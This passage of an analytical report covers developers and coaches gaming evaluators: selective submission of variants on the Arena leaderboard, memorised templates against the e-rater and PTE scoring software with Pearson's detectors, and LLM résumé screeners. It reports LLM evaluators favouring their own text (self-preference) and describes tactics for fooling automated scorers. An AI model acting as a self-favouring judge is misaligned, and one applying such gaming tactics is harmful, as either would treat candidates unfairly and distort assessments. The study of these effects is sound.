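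The operators answered, correctly, that the difference between the identical copies was ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way, and if these are 95% intervals, a gap of 17 points is only 1.1 standard errors. But a developer who can publish the higher of two such scores still gains about 6 points on average from noise. The 38-point gap between the larger models is about 2.2 standard errors, which is probably too much for luck alone, so one version may well have been better at winning votes.

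A gain of 10 points would hardly change how often a model wins, but it can change the model's rank. Near the Cohere models on the leaderboard, neighboring models were three or four points apart, so a 10-point gain would move a model up two or three places.

### Why real variants complicate the sum

The 27 variants of a real model are unlikely to be equally good. Companies often finish development with several candidates that have different strengths, so picking the highest score selects for quality as well as luck. Suppose the variants' true strengths have a standard deviation of 10 points (an illustrative figure). With 3,464 votes each, the top scorer of the 27 lands about 22 points above the average variant, and about 18 of those points reflect greater true strength. With 163 votes each, it lands about 49 points above the average, but only 8 of those points reflect greater true strength.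 The operators argue that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and with thousands of votes per variant, most of the gain may indeed come from finding a better model.

Even the real part of the gain is an advantage over a developer who enters only one model. It also measures only what voters like, and a variant can win more votes because its answers are more accurate or merely because they are friendlier.

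Variants' scores can also be correlated. On a benchmark with a fixed list of questions, 27 versions of one model will tend to get the same questions right, so a lucky set of questions raises all their scores. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the best variant's expected gain from luck is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.56 reduces it from 2.0 standard deviations to 1.3. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how large a lead has to be before it counts as evidence of a better model. In their scenarios, 27 related variants required the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones.

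This discount hardly applies to the Arena. Different visitors ask each variant different questions, and Yang and Chen found correlations close to zero between the scores of models from the same company. The full figure of 2 standard deviations is therefore about right for the Arena, but would be too high for most benchmarks with fixed questions.

The calculation also assumes that the company prepares all its variants in advance. A company can instead use the results of the first ten to work out what voters liked, and build the next ten accordingly. Yang and Chen exclude this case from their guarantee because later variants depend on earlier scores. The gain from learning this way could be much larger than 10 points, but nobody outside the companies has measured it.

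Unlike gains from learning, gains from luck fade once a model is public, because new visitors vote on it without bias in its favour. If the Arena pools old and new votes equally, a model that enters with 3,000 votes and 11 points of luck still has 6.6 of those points after 2,000 new votes and 1.1 after 27,000. The operators rely on this when they write that the bias diminishes to zero. But this takes time, and a high rank attracts the most attention at launch.

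Many of these ranks were weakly supported to begin with. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers on another board, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and in 391 of them the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even without any hidden variants. When they fitted the Bradley–Terry model to 135,632 public Arena battles, the experimental Llama 4 ranked in the top ten, about one standard error ahead of its neighbour. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the same weakness in rankings where every entry is public. In one example, two tied leaders had a 30.5% and a 29.0% chance of keeping the lead, while the model in third place had a 26.4% chance of taking it. A developer that picks its luckiest variant can therefore mislead readers who look only at the order, but readers who check the margins of error lose little.

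### Unequal shares of the data

Testing also gives developers data. Every battle sends them a real question from a real user, and they may learn which answer the user preferred. Singh and colleagues estimated how much of this went to whom:

| Recipient | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All proprietary models together, including those of OpenAI and Google | 61.4% |
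| 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

Private variants were one reason some developers received more of the Arena's prompts than others. Cohere received 5.9% of the prompts when it had one variant on the Arena and 19.4% when it had three. Another reason was how often the Arena picked each model for a battle. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all battles in a day, while the highest daily figure for a Reka model was 3.3%. The operators say they show the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

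Access to Arena data also depended on who ran the model. A company that runs its own model sees every question the Arena sends to it. A developer whose model ran on someone else's servers was often limited to public data or, on request, a fifth of its own battles.

The Arena's removal of older models contributed less. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had practically stopped appearing, although the official list of retired models had only 47. The share that had practically stopped appearing was 80% for proprietary models and 88–89% for open ones, a much smaller difference than the one in how often the two groups appeared.

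To test how much Arena data might help, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, changing only the share of Arena data in the training data (0%, 30% or 70%). They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, compared each answer with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of similar size.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
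|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly, and Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were specific to the Arena. Some of the gain may still be real improvement, because a model trained on questions people really ask should get better at answering them, and a multiple-choice test is a poor way to detect this. The experiment had no human graders or other outside check on the answers, so it can't distinguish better answers from ones that merely suit the judge.

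The operators fairly objected that the experiment doesn't support a claim about scores on the Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a static test without human votes. ArenaHard had matched the Arena's ranking closely, with a correlation of 98.6%, but the match may not hold once developers train for it. The experiment also can't show that Google or OpenAI used their data in this way. Singh and colleagues think they probably did, because a high rank is valuable.

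Submitting the best of many variants could raise a developer's score more if an LLM judge replaced the human voters. In Messing's projections for 3,464 votes per model, the best of 27 variants gains 10 points with human voters but 41 with a single LLM judge and a single prompt. The gain is larger because differences between human voters average out as votes accumulate, but a single judge's quirks do not. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduces the projected gain to 7 points. The 41-point figure assumes that developers can choose the judge and prompt that suit them, as they can when they run a benchmark themselves. If the benchmark's owner fixes both, developers can only search for variants that happen to score well with that judge.

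The Arena has begun to use LLM judges for some purposes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, an LLM has judged since October 2026 whether AI agents' computer commands failed because of the agents' own mistakes. These judgments are used to calculate one of the scores on a newer leaderboard for agents.

### The dispute over equal access

Singh and colleagues wrote that the private testing policy was undisclosed and favoured a few preferred providers. The operators replied that they had published their policy on unreleased models on 1 March 2024, and that any provider could submit as many variants as the system had room for. They said large labs submitted more because they developed more models. They added that Cohere itself had tested 9 unreleased models since January 2025, including image models, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

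Both accounts could be true. In the same reply, the operators promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that all providers could test multiple variants, which implies that the existing version did not. Cohere's staff did not learn that others were doing so until November 2024, when they wrote to ask why their own model was appearing so rarely. An option open to everyone still favours the companies that know about it, and regular contact with the operators is a good way to find out. Galanter attributed similar advantages, advance intelligence and informal relations, to repeat players in court.

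The study and the leaderboard's operators give similar figures for the share of open models. The operators objected that the study put it at only 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the study's figure for open-weight models gives 38.6%.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Cohere had entered five models or model families by March 2025 and competes with the companies that the study criticises. The researchers disclosed this, and their co-authors included academics from Princeton, Stanford, MIT and other institutions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with an abstract that attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta. The leaderboard's operators need the cooperation of the large labs and now run a business that depends on the leaderboard's reputation.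 In a post introducing the company, LMArena defended code-named testing as a way for developers to learn what to release and for the community to try new models early.

The study measured unequal access well, but it is less certain who gained from it. Companies with more models and more battles did tend to have higher scores. As with repeat players in court, though, wealth could explain this as well as repetition could. Separating the two would require the scores of the variants that the companies didn't release.

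### Five proposed reforms and what became of them

Singh and colleagues recommended five changes. The Arena had fully adopted one of them by late October 2026, judging by its policy at the time, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including those of private variants | Not adopted. Developers receive private results and can withdraw unreleased models. |
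| Limit private variants per provider, for example to three at a time | Not adopted. The only limit is the system's capacity. |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted. The criteria are age, availability, price and score. |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Partly adopted. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with exceptions, and the scoring corrects for uneven numbers of battles. |
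| List every model that the Arena retires | Adopted. The operators keep a public list. |

In a May 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) promised to mark a new model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes if its developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. A developer with exactly 10 variants would have avoided the mark, although picking the best of 10 gives about three quarters of the boost from luck that picking the best of 27 does. In September 2025, LMArena replaced this with a "preliminary" mark for any model tested anonymously before its release, regardless of the number of variants.

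The mark is a caution to readers and doesn't change the score. Counting only the votes visitors cast after a model's release would remove the luck of selection. The Arena can do this kind of recalculation. In July 2026 it recomputed Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since 1 July, without giving a reason in its changelog.

A newer rule addresses the problem with Llama 4. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy dated 30 April 2026, requires a developer that wants a score before public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. This protects readers from a score that belongs to a different model, but the developer can still choose the model it releases from any number of private candidates.

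The operators may have backed away from a promise to share data. In May 2025 they promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year, but both 2026 policies refer only to "a fraction" of the data. The operators still give each developer conversation data from the tests of its unreleased models. At least 20% of battles must now be between two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one.

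A limit of three variants would cut the expected luck at launch from 10 points to about 4 if it applied to the whole development of a model. But Singh and colleagues' example was a limit of three at a time, which would let a company with nine months test 27 variants in monthly groups of three, learning from each group. Publishing every score would be harder to get around, since readers could count the attempts and correct for them. Yang and Chen suggest that a leaderboard should ask for the number of candidates and a record showing that the developer had settled on them before seeing any results. Another approach is to reveal less with each test, as in the Ladder mechanism, which reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

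Nobody seems to have measured whether the reforms reduced the advantage of companies that test heavily. The only effect the operators have reported is that the corrected scoring of July 2025 widened the margins of error and so produced more ties. Outsiders can't measure much more without the private results, and in September 2026 Yang and Chen still had no complete records of private candidates for any leaderboard. The operators could check for the advantage by comparing each model's score before its release with its score from later votes alone. If companies still benefit from picking variants that scored well by luck, scores should drop after release, and most for the companies that tested the most variants.

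## Test preparation and automated scoring of English exams

Most people who need an exam result for a university place or a visa sit the exam once or a few times. A coaching school sends students to the same exam every month and can compare their results, so it can learn far more about the scoring software than any one student could. Exam companies have studied this for years, but they have published more about catching memorised answers than about who benefits from them.

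### E-rater and shell text

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE) is a test for applicants to graduate school. Its owner, the American testing organisation ETS, has scored its essays partly by machine since 2008. The program, *e-rater*, is much simpler than an LLM judge. It measures features such as grammatical errors, word length, the rarity of the vocabulary, and the number and length of an essay's parts. It then adds these measurements, weighted so that the total matches human scores on past essays as closely as possible.

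For the GRE, ETS chose a version of e-rater that takes almost no account of the topic. It left out two features that compare an essay's vocabulary with other answers to the same question, because they hardly improved the match with human scores. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) reports that, on one type of essay, e-rater's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with a human rater's without these features and 0.80 with them. The correlation between two human raters was lower, at 0.74. People who write fluent sentences of their own usually have something relevant to say as well, so software can predict the human score without checking relevance, but this stops working when the sentences come from a coach.

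The clearest evidence of a problem came from mainland China. In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) looked for the causes of gaps between machine and human scores. Wendler and Bridgeman's collection gives the figures, in what appears to be an earlier summary of the same study. The figures cover "issue" essays, which ask for the candidate's view of a general claim and are scored from 1 to 6.

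| Test centre | Essays | Human average | E-rater average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.45 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.07 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.03 |
| Japan | 303 | 3.18 | 3.16 | −0.02 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.03 |

The gap for mainland China is 0.68 standard deviations. ETS regards anything above 0.10 as a warning sign.

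Taiwan is the most useful comparison with mainland China because most candidates in both places speak Mandarin, yet e-rater scored Taiwan's candidates slightly lower than people did. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, suggests that Mandarin speakers may benefit because e-rater's classroom version catches only about 40% of mistakes with articles such as "the", but that would not by itself explain the difference between the two groups. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, found the same contrast in another sample. They suggested that coaching schools in mainland China were responsible, because these schools have students memorise large chunks of generic, grammatical text.

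ETS calls such wording *shell text*. It fits almost any topic, and the candidate adds the content. *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, a post on the tutor's blog TOEFL Resources, reproduces passages from the 2018 report. According to those passages, raters found shell text throughout the essays from China. ETS had trained them to treat it neutrally and look for original ideas beyond it. E-rater had no such training and so "may be overscoring" essays that contain a lot of it.

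This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the researchers inferred the coaching from the essays and the test takers' country, and other explanations are possible. *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans for Demographic-Based Groups* (Ramineni, Williamson and Weng, 2014) found that e-rater penalized language errors too little and gave too much credit for length, and the Chinese essays were longer than average and had more errors.

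The gap was smaller on "argument" essays, which ask for a critique of a short passage. Bridgeman and colleagues took this as support for their explanation, because memorised text is harder to work into a critique. But the raters in the 2018 report noticed shell text particularly in argument essays. The gap may instead have been smaller because those essays often ran to only three paragraphs, and e-rater gives longer essays higher scores.

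### What the higher machine scores were worth

At the time of these studies, inflated e-rater scores did not raise GRE candidates' results, because ETS used e-rater only to check the human rater. If the two scores were within half a point of each other, the human score stood. Otherwise, a second person read the essay, and ETS averaged the two human scores. By 2020, however, according to ETS's website as quoted by Perelman, the final score was the average of the human and machine scores if they closely agreed. If "closely" still meant within half a point, shell text could then add up to a quarter of a point to an essay's score.

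E-rater had more influence on the TOEFL, ETS's English exam. For years a person and e-rater each scored the essay, and ETS brought in a second person only if the two scores differed by 1.5 points or more on a five-point scale. TOEFL Resources' *A Few More E-Rater Notes* calculates that memorised text in one of the two essays could add up to 2.25 points to a writing score out of 30. Averaging with the human score halves a 1.5-point error to 0.75, averaging with the other essay halves it again to 0.375, and conversion to the 30-point scale multiplies it by six. The average gap for Chinese candidates on the TOEFL was 0.25 standard deviations, well under half the gap on the GRE.

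According to the same tutor, coaches write a sentence saying that the essay topic improves people's health, with a gap for the topic, and follow it with a general remark about health. Five or six such pairs, on subjects like careers, creativity and relationships, cover most questions. A student who uses them in both body paragraphs has 15–20% of the essay already written in perfect English. Richer students can pay a teacher for sentences that nobody else has.

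Private sentences of this kind would get past the software ETS uses to find passages shared between candidates' GRE essays. ETS also tries to discourage general memorised answers by asking narrower questions. Since 2011, the GRE's essay questions have come with specific instructions, such as to examine an argument's unstated assumptions. In an ETS trial of the new questions with 17,356 essays, e-rater agreed with human raters about as well as before. But the writers were volunteers with little at stake and no reason to recite a template, so the trial couldn't show whether the instructions deter anyone from doing so.

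ETS has also studied what happens when it gives candidates the essay topics in advance, which should help those who lack access to the topics that coaching schools collect. Researchers sent candidates 27, 54 or 108 topics before a real exam, and most candidates practised on them for less than an hour. Publishing the topics may therefore narrow the gap between coached and uncoached candidates less than one would hope.

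### The BABEL generator

Perelman, a retired director of writing programs, set out to show that e-rater ignores meaning. In 2014 he and three students built the BABEL generator in four weekly meetings. The program turns one to three keywords into a nonsensical essay. One of its essays contains the sentence "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind."

Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to ETS's paid practice site for the GRE. All scored at least 4 out of 6. Sixteen scored 6, including the one about assassination, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the limit. Perelman had made the longer essays by shuffling together the paragraphs of two shorter ones.

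ETS researchers later built a filter that recognises BABEL essays. Perelman objects that candidates could not use the generator in an exam room anyway, but coaches can still teach them to pad their essays and memorise rare words. The updated e-rater still gave the nonsense essays middling marks, mostly 4s for issue essays and 3s for argument essays. ETS researchers also found that replacing 5% of the words in genuine essays with longer, rarer ones raised scores only modestly. In the real GRE, a person would also have read the nonsense essays. The BABEL essays show that e-rater could badly misjudge a text, but they came from a critic of the software and gave no candidate an advantage.

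### Templates on the PTE

Templates matter more on an exam where software decides the score. Pearson, a British education company, launched the Pearson Test of English (PTE) Academic in 2009 with automated scoring, and human raters handled only anomalous answers. Universities accept the test's results, as do governments for visa and residency decisions.

*Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) describes a "content gatekeeper" that the software had from the start. This set of rules gave zero to any answer that was the wrong length, unintelligible, in another language or completely off topic. Early research found that it worked well.

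Coaches got around it with templates that have slots for the topic. PTE candidates must write a 200–300-word essay. One widely shared template opens "In this burgeoning epoch of science and technology" and marks where to insert the subject of the question. The result can look relevant, and human raters had trouble spotting it too. In the Describe Image speaking task, candidates have 40 seconds to describe a picture. One template is to say that they can see colours, shapes and numbers, and then list some. Some candidates decide which colours and numbers to list before seeing the picture. Hughes and Clesham, who both work for Pearson, say these answers don't score especially high.

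Pearson checked whether candidates were memorising answers to particular questions, which would have meant the questions had leaked. Instead, it found the same templates in answers to many different questions. A coach can therefore give all clients the same text to memorise, whatever their exam date.

### The template repository and the gaming score

In 2022 Pearson introduced software to detect templates in essays and in two speaking tasks, Describe Image and Retell Lecture. For essays it works as follows:

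1. Software compares a large number of real answers and extracts the long passages they have in common. It also stores shorter pieces, called sub-templates, because candidates mix parts of several templates.
2. Researchers check the collection and leave out ordinary phrases such as "in conclusion". They can trace every template that remains to a website or forum that tells candidates to memorise it.
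3. The software compares each new answer with this repository. It measures how similar the answer is to known templates, how densely the template text is packed, how much the candidate wrote independently and how well the answer hangs together.
4. A model trained on human judgments combines the measurements into a *gaming score* between 0 and 1. The higher the score, the more likely it is that a human rater would call the answer gamed.

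If the gaming score was over a threshold, the answer received zero. For the speaking tasks, Pearson's staff built the repository by hand.

*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for essays in more detail. The software checks the essay a few words at a time for near matches in the templates and the question, so changing a word here and there doesn't hide the copying. It counts words that match neither as the candidate's own. If a 250-word essay has 150 words from a template and 30 from the question, the other 70 words, or 28%, are the candidate's own. The model receives only counts and percentages like these, not the wording, so Pearson can add a new template to the list without retraining the model.

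### False alarms and missed templates

Pearson tested its software against pairs of human raters who worked independently and didn't know the gaming scores. Hughes and Clesham report these results:

| | Essays | Spoken answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the sample | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Raters agreed with each other | 1,530 | 823 |
| Raters disagreed | 470 | 177 |
| Software flagged an answer that both raters had cleared | 16 | 0 |
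| False positives left after Pearson's review | 0 | 0 |

Pearson puts the initial false positive rate for essays at about 1%, or 16 out of 1,530. But the 1,530 include essays that both raters considered gamed, which can't be false positives. The relevant rate for an honest candidate is the one among essays that both raters cleared. Pearson doesn't say how many of those there were, but if they made up half of the 1,530, the rate was 2.1%.

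The results also leave out the essays on which the raters disagreed, nearly a quarter of the total, where a mistake is most likely. Pearson, which was evaluating its own system, reduced the 16 apparent errors to zero by reviewing those essays and deciding that the software had been right. Pearson may be correct, since all 16 contained a lot of text from known templates, and a rater who has never seen a template can easily miss it. Samant and colleagues observe that raters often give the benefit of the doubt at first and recognise a template only after seeing nearly the same words several times. Still, a review of essays already known to be flagged is weaker evidence than the blind ratings.

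These figures don't show how much gaming the software missed, but Samant and colleagues estimate this from a much smaller test. Human raters had marked 55 of 106 essays as heavily templated. The software flagged 32 of those and missed 23, or 42%. Some of the missed essays used templates that weren't in the repository, and in others the human raters had been stricter than the software. It flagged none of the other 51, although with so few essays the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 6%. The software misses so many because Pearson set a high threshold, to avoid giving honest candidates a zero.

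Candidates also changed their templates. After the first release, the share of answers the software flagged fell steadily. Pearson's researchers doubted that candidates had given up templates, and they found new ones in recent answers and on social media. Influencers were telling their followers that "PTE banned templates" and that the algorithm had changed. Over several months, the detection rate jumped with each new release and then declined as new advice spread. Pearson has withheld the percentages and dates, so outsiders can't tell how long an update stays effective.

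These cycles are some of the best evidence that intermediaries adapt to an evaluator faster than their clients could. A candidate who sits the exam twice wouldn't notice that detection had changed, but influencers and coaches hear about it from one another within months. An update may mostly hurt candidates who learned an old template and didn't hear that it had stopped working.

Some of the new advice is better for candidates' English. According to Samant and colleagues, online videos increasingly warn that a template alone won't earn a high score and candidates must address the question, fill the gaps with more than single words and avoid mistakes in what they add. Detection has apparently shifted some effort from gaming the test to improving English, though the evidence is Pearson's impression of the videos, not a measurement of candidates' English.

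### Human scoring alongside the machine

In 2024 Pearson began having human raters score the content of every Describe Image and Retell Lecture answer alongside the software. The rater also sees the gaming score summarized as one of three grades, from "Little to no evidence of gaming" to "Significant evidence of gaming". If the rater and the software disagree on the content score, a senior rater decides. The software can recognize far more templates than any rater, but Pearson didn't trust it to give a zero in borderline cases, which a rater can judge.

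We can't learn much from Pearson's test of the arrangement. Pearson calculated 998 people's speaking scores with and without the human raters, and the two sets had a correlation of 0.95. This correlation can't confirm Hughes and Clesham's expectation that honest candidates will see no change, because it would be just as high if human scoring had lowered everyone's result by five points. The raters also worked without the gaming summaries, so Pearson didn't test the combined system.

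Further changes in August 2025 extended human scoring to essays. According to Pearson's *Updates to PTE Academic*, they apply to tests taken after 7 August and include two new speaking tasks, in which candidates summarise a group discussion and respond to an everyday situation. Pearson's *PTE changes 2025* says that a person and the software now both score the content of answers to 7 of the 22 question types, including the essay and both new tasks. If their scores differ, a second person decides.

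Coaches now have to satisfy many human readers as well as the software on content. Software alone still scores pronunciation and fluency, so coaches can study how it scores those, as before. The coaching firm E2Language has changed its marketing in response. Its *PTE in 2026* calls templates obsolete and offers "flexible frameworks, not rigid scripts". Frameworks and scripts differ by degree, and Pearson's own raters disagreed about where to draw the line in about one answer in five.

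It is not known whether human scoring has reduced the benefit of coaching. The changes make this possible to test, because Pearson left two related exams, PTE Core and PTE Home, unchanged. If templates had been raising scores on PTE Academic, people who retook it after August 2025 should have gained less than earlier repeaters, while gains from retaking PTE Core should not have fallen.

### People who take the PTE repeatedly

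For the Pearson-funded study *Drawing on repeat test takers to study test preparation practices*, Knoch, Huisman and colleagues (2020) interviewed 60 people who had recently taken PTE Academic more than once and had prepared on their own rather than in a class. They prepared strategically, changing their approach according to their previous results. Significant improvements were most common in speaking, where people used a variety of strategies, some of which had nothing to do with speaking English well. In a passage that Hughes and Clesham quote, the researchers attribute such strategies partly to Australia's strict language requirements for permanent residency, which they say encourage people to try whatever they think will work, whether or not it improves their English.

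This is direct evidence that repeat candidates adapt to the exam and that many eventually score higher. It doesn't show that the adaptation caused the increase. The interviewees kept learning English between attempts, and people tend to retake an exam after an unluckily low score, so their next score would rise on average even if they did nothing. The interviews included no comparison group of people who prepared differently.

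A larger study of repeat test-takers had less encouraging results. In *Examining sources of variability in repeaters' L2 writing scores*, Barkaoui (2019) followed 1,000 people who had taken PTE Academic at least three times. Their writing scores rose at first and then fell. Measures of retesting, such as the number of attempts and the time between them, were not significantly associated with the changes. Initial English proficiency best predicted how a person's writing score changed. The later fall may partly reflect who was still taking the exam, since people stop once they have the score they need. Knoch and colleagues found the most improvement in speaking, which Barkaoui didn't study, so the two results are compatible. Both studies predate the detection software.

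Retaking a test can also improve a candidate's chance of passing without any learning, through best-of-N selection. Suppose a visa requires one result above a threshold, and a candidate's true level is one standard error below it. The chance of passing by luck is 16% on one attempt and 58% over five, if the errors are independent. Template detectors will not reduce this advantage, which goes to candidates who can afford the fees.

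Exam companies have begun to sell repeated practice separately from the exam. ETS has used its speech-scoring software, SpeechRater, in TOEFL practice tests since 2006 and also offers it to learning platforms. My Speaking Score licenses the software so that customers can track their scores over repeated practice (*What is SpeechRater?*). Pearson sells practice tests for PTE Academic that run on the official scoring engine. On 1 September 2026, it launched a practice tool with immediate AI scoring and feedback on every question (Pearson, 2026). Candidates get two diagnostic tests free and pay for most of the rest. A first-time candidate can now collect more feedback in a weekend than an earlier candidate got from several sittings, and can use it to learn English or to find out what the software fails to detect.

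### Candidates, coaches or neither

Candidates who used templates probably gained for a while. Samant and colleagues attribute the spread of templates to "early successes", and Pearson would hardly have spent more than five years on research if the templates had never worked. But no published study compares the scores of coached and uncoached candidates with an independent measure of their English.

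Since 2022 a template has been a gamble, because a detected one can bring a zero. Let *h* be the score a candidate would earn honestly, *t* the score with an undetected template and *p* the chance of detection. The template pays on average only if

(1 − *p*) × *t* > *h*.

In the small test of 106 essays, *p* was 0.58 for heavily templated essays, so a template would have to raise the score to 2.4 times the honest score to be worth using. Only candidates who could write very little unaided would benefit. If a new template is detected only 10% of the time, the threshold falls to 1.11 times the honest score, and many more candidates would be tempted. The value of coaching therefore depends heavily on how recent it is, which favours people who can pay for the latest advice.

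Much of the advice may be worthless. Hughes and Clesham describe coaches who tell candidates to repeat only part of a sentence in a task that asks for all of it, to fill silences with irrelevant phrases, or to speak like a robot, unnaturally fast or with a British accent. They say this advice rests on mistaken assumptions about the software. Pearson has an interest in saying so, and it hasn't published the effect of each trick on scores. But coaches could easily be mistaken, because the score report gives only an overall result and scores for reading, listening, speaking and writing. It doesn't show which answers did well or whether one of them received a zero. Coaches can pool the reports of many clients, but clients differ in ability and luck, and some who followed bad advice will have passed.

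Coaching firms may therefore have gained more reliably than their clients. Clients pay before the exam, and each change to the software gives the firms something new to teach. But the firms' income from PTE coaching isn't public, and neither is the share of their clients who would have passed without them.

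## Job applicants and AI screening

Many job seekers send dozens of applications within a few months, so they may quickly become repeat players. They may even meet the same evaluator at different companies. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many employers screen résumés with general-purpose language models they haven't adapted to the task.

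But applicants learn little from each attempt. Unlike exam candidates, who get a score, they often get no reason for a rejection. The campaign group Privacy International investigated two recruitment platforms for *Humanless Resources?* (2026) and found little or no explanation of how the software turned a CV into a score.

Suppose 5% of a person's applications lead to an interview, and a better opening paragraph would raise this to 7.5%. The applicant would have to send about 750 applications with each version, or 1,500 in all, for the difference to reach two standard errors. A résumé service with 500 clients could collect 1,500 results from three applications per client, if the clients reported back. An applicant working alone can get a better writing tool with far less effort, so tools may matter more than repetition. Most research so far is about tools.

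### Cover letters from eleven models

The largest test is by Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. They asked whether the model that writes a cover letter affects the candidate's score when the candidate stays the same:

1. They chose ten real job advertisements, from primary school teacher to chief financial officer, and matched 50 real CVs to each. The 25 CVs whose text was most similar to the advertisement formed the high-fit group, and the other 25 the moderate-fit group.
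2. Eleven models each wrote a letter for every candidate, 5,500 letters in all. Nine of the models ran on remote servers, as commercial models usually do. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, are small enough to run on a laptop.
3. The nine server-based models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10, using the CV alone, the letter alone, or both. They repeated every scoring four times.

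This came to 18,000 evaluations of CVs alone and 198,000 for each of the other two conditions, or 414,000 in total.

When the evaluators saw only the letter, letters from Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and letters from Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.53 points below it. All nine evaluators disfavoured letters from the two local models. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest average advantage for any model fell to 0.12 points. By comparison, high-fit candidates scored 2.25 points more than moderate-fit ones on their CVs alone. The order of the models also changed, although the local models stayed at the bottom. GPT-4o-mini went from 0.44 points above average to 0.05 below, while GPT-5-mini went from 0.12 below to 0.12 above.

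A tenth of a point can still decide who makes a shortlist when many candidates have similar scores. To measure this, Pagan and colleagues ranked the 50 candidates for each job by the evaluator's CV scores. They gave the top 25 candidates letters written by one model and the bottom 25 letters written by another, then counted how many candidates moved from the bottom half into the top half. Even when everyone used the same model, about 8% of the top 25, or two people, lost their places. In the worst pairing, with the top 25 using Llama-3.1-8B and the bottom 25 using DeepSeek V3.2, a further 1.8 people lost theirs.

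That is the largest effect among 110 pairings, and it assumes that all the stronger candidates have the weaker tool. In a real pool, where both groups use a mixture of tools, fewer people would lose their places because of the tool they used. Unlike real applicants, the candidates also hadn't chosen the jobs.

Pagan and colleagues treat the local models as stand-ins for applicants who can't afford a subscription. But both models are small, so the experiment can't separate the effect of running a model locally from the effect of its size. These applicants may well use a free chatbot rather than install a model on a laptop.

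Measurable features of the text explained most of the pattern. Letters scored higher when their content was closer to the job advertisement, and this counted nearly three times as much as the next feature, readability. All nine evaluators also gave longer letters higher scores, and DeepSeek-R1-8B wrote the shortest letters, averaging 288 words. An applicant who knew this could ask any model for a longer letter that kept closer to the advertisement. A coach could give every client the same advice, which might make up for part of the difference between tools. Human recruiters also want letters that address the job, so following this advice isn't clearly gaming the evaluator.

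### Self-preference

*Self-preference* is a language model's tendency to rate its own text above comparable text from other writers. In Pagan and colleagues' test with both documents, it was strongest in DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 0.22 points, and close to zero in Claude Haiku 4.5.

The effect looks much larger when a model compares its own writing with a person's. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. They had each model write a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé, then choose between that summary and the human one.

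Xu and colleagues define bias as how often a model chooses its own text minus how often it chooses the human's. After controlling for length, style and overlap with the rest of the résumé, they found a bias of 67% to 82% in the larger models, which means these models chose their own summaries about 84% to 91% of the time. The researchers also compared three models with human readers, and these models often chose their own summaries even when the readers thought the human-written ones were better.

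To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool had five candidates, and each candidate appeared twice, once with a summary written by a human and once with a summary written by the evaluator. The evaluator shortlisted four of the ten résumés. Résumés with the evaluator's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with the largest differences in fields such as sales and accounting.

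Applicants may get most of this advantage by using any capable model, even if it isn't the employer's, because the advantage is measured against human writing. Comparisons between summaries by different models gave mixed results. DeepSeek-V3 somewhat favoured its own summaries over those of GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3-70B, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

Xu and colleagues tried two defences. One was to tell the evaluator to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text. The other was to combine its vote with those of two much smaller models that showed little self-preference.

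| Evaluator | Bias with no defence | Bias after the instruction | Bias with the panel of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

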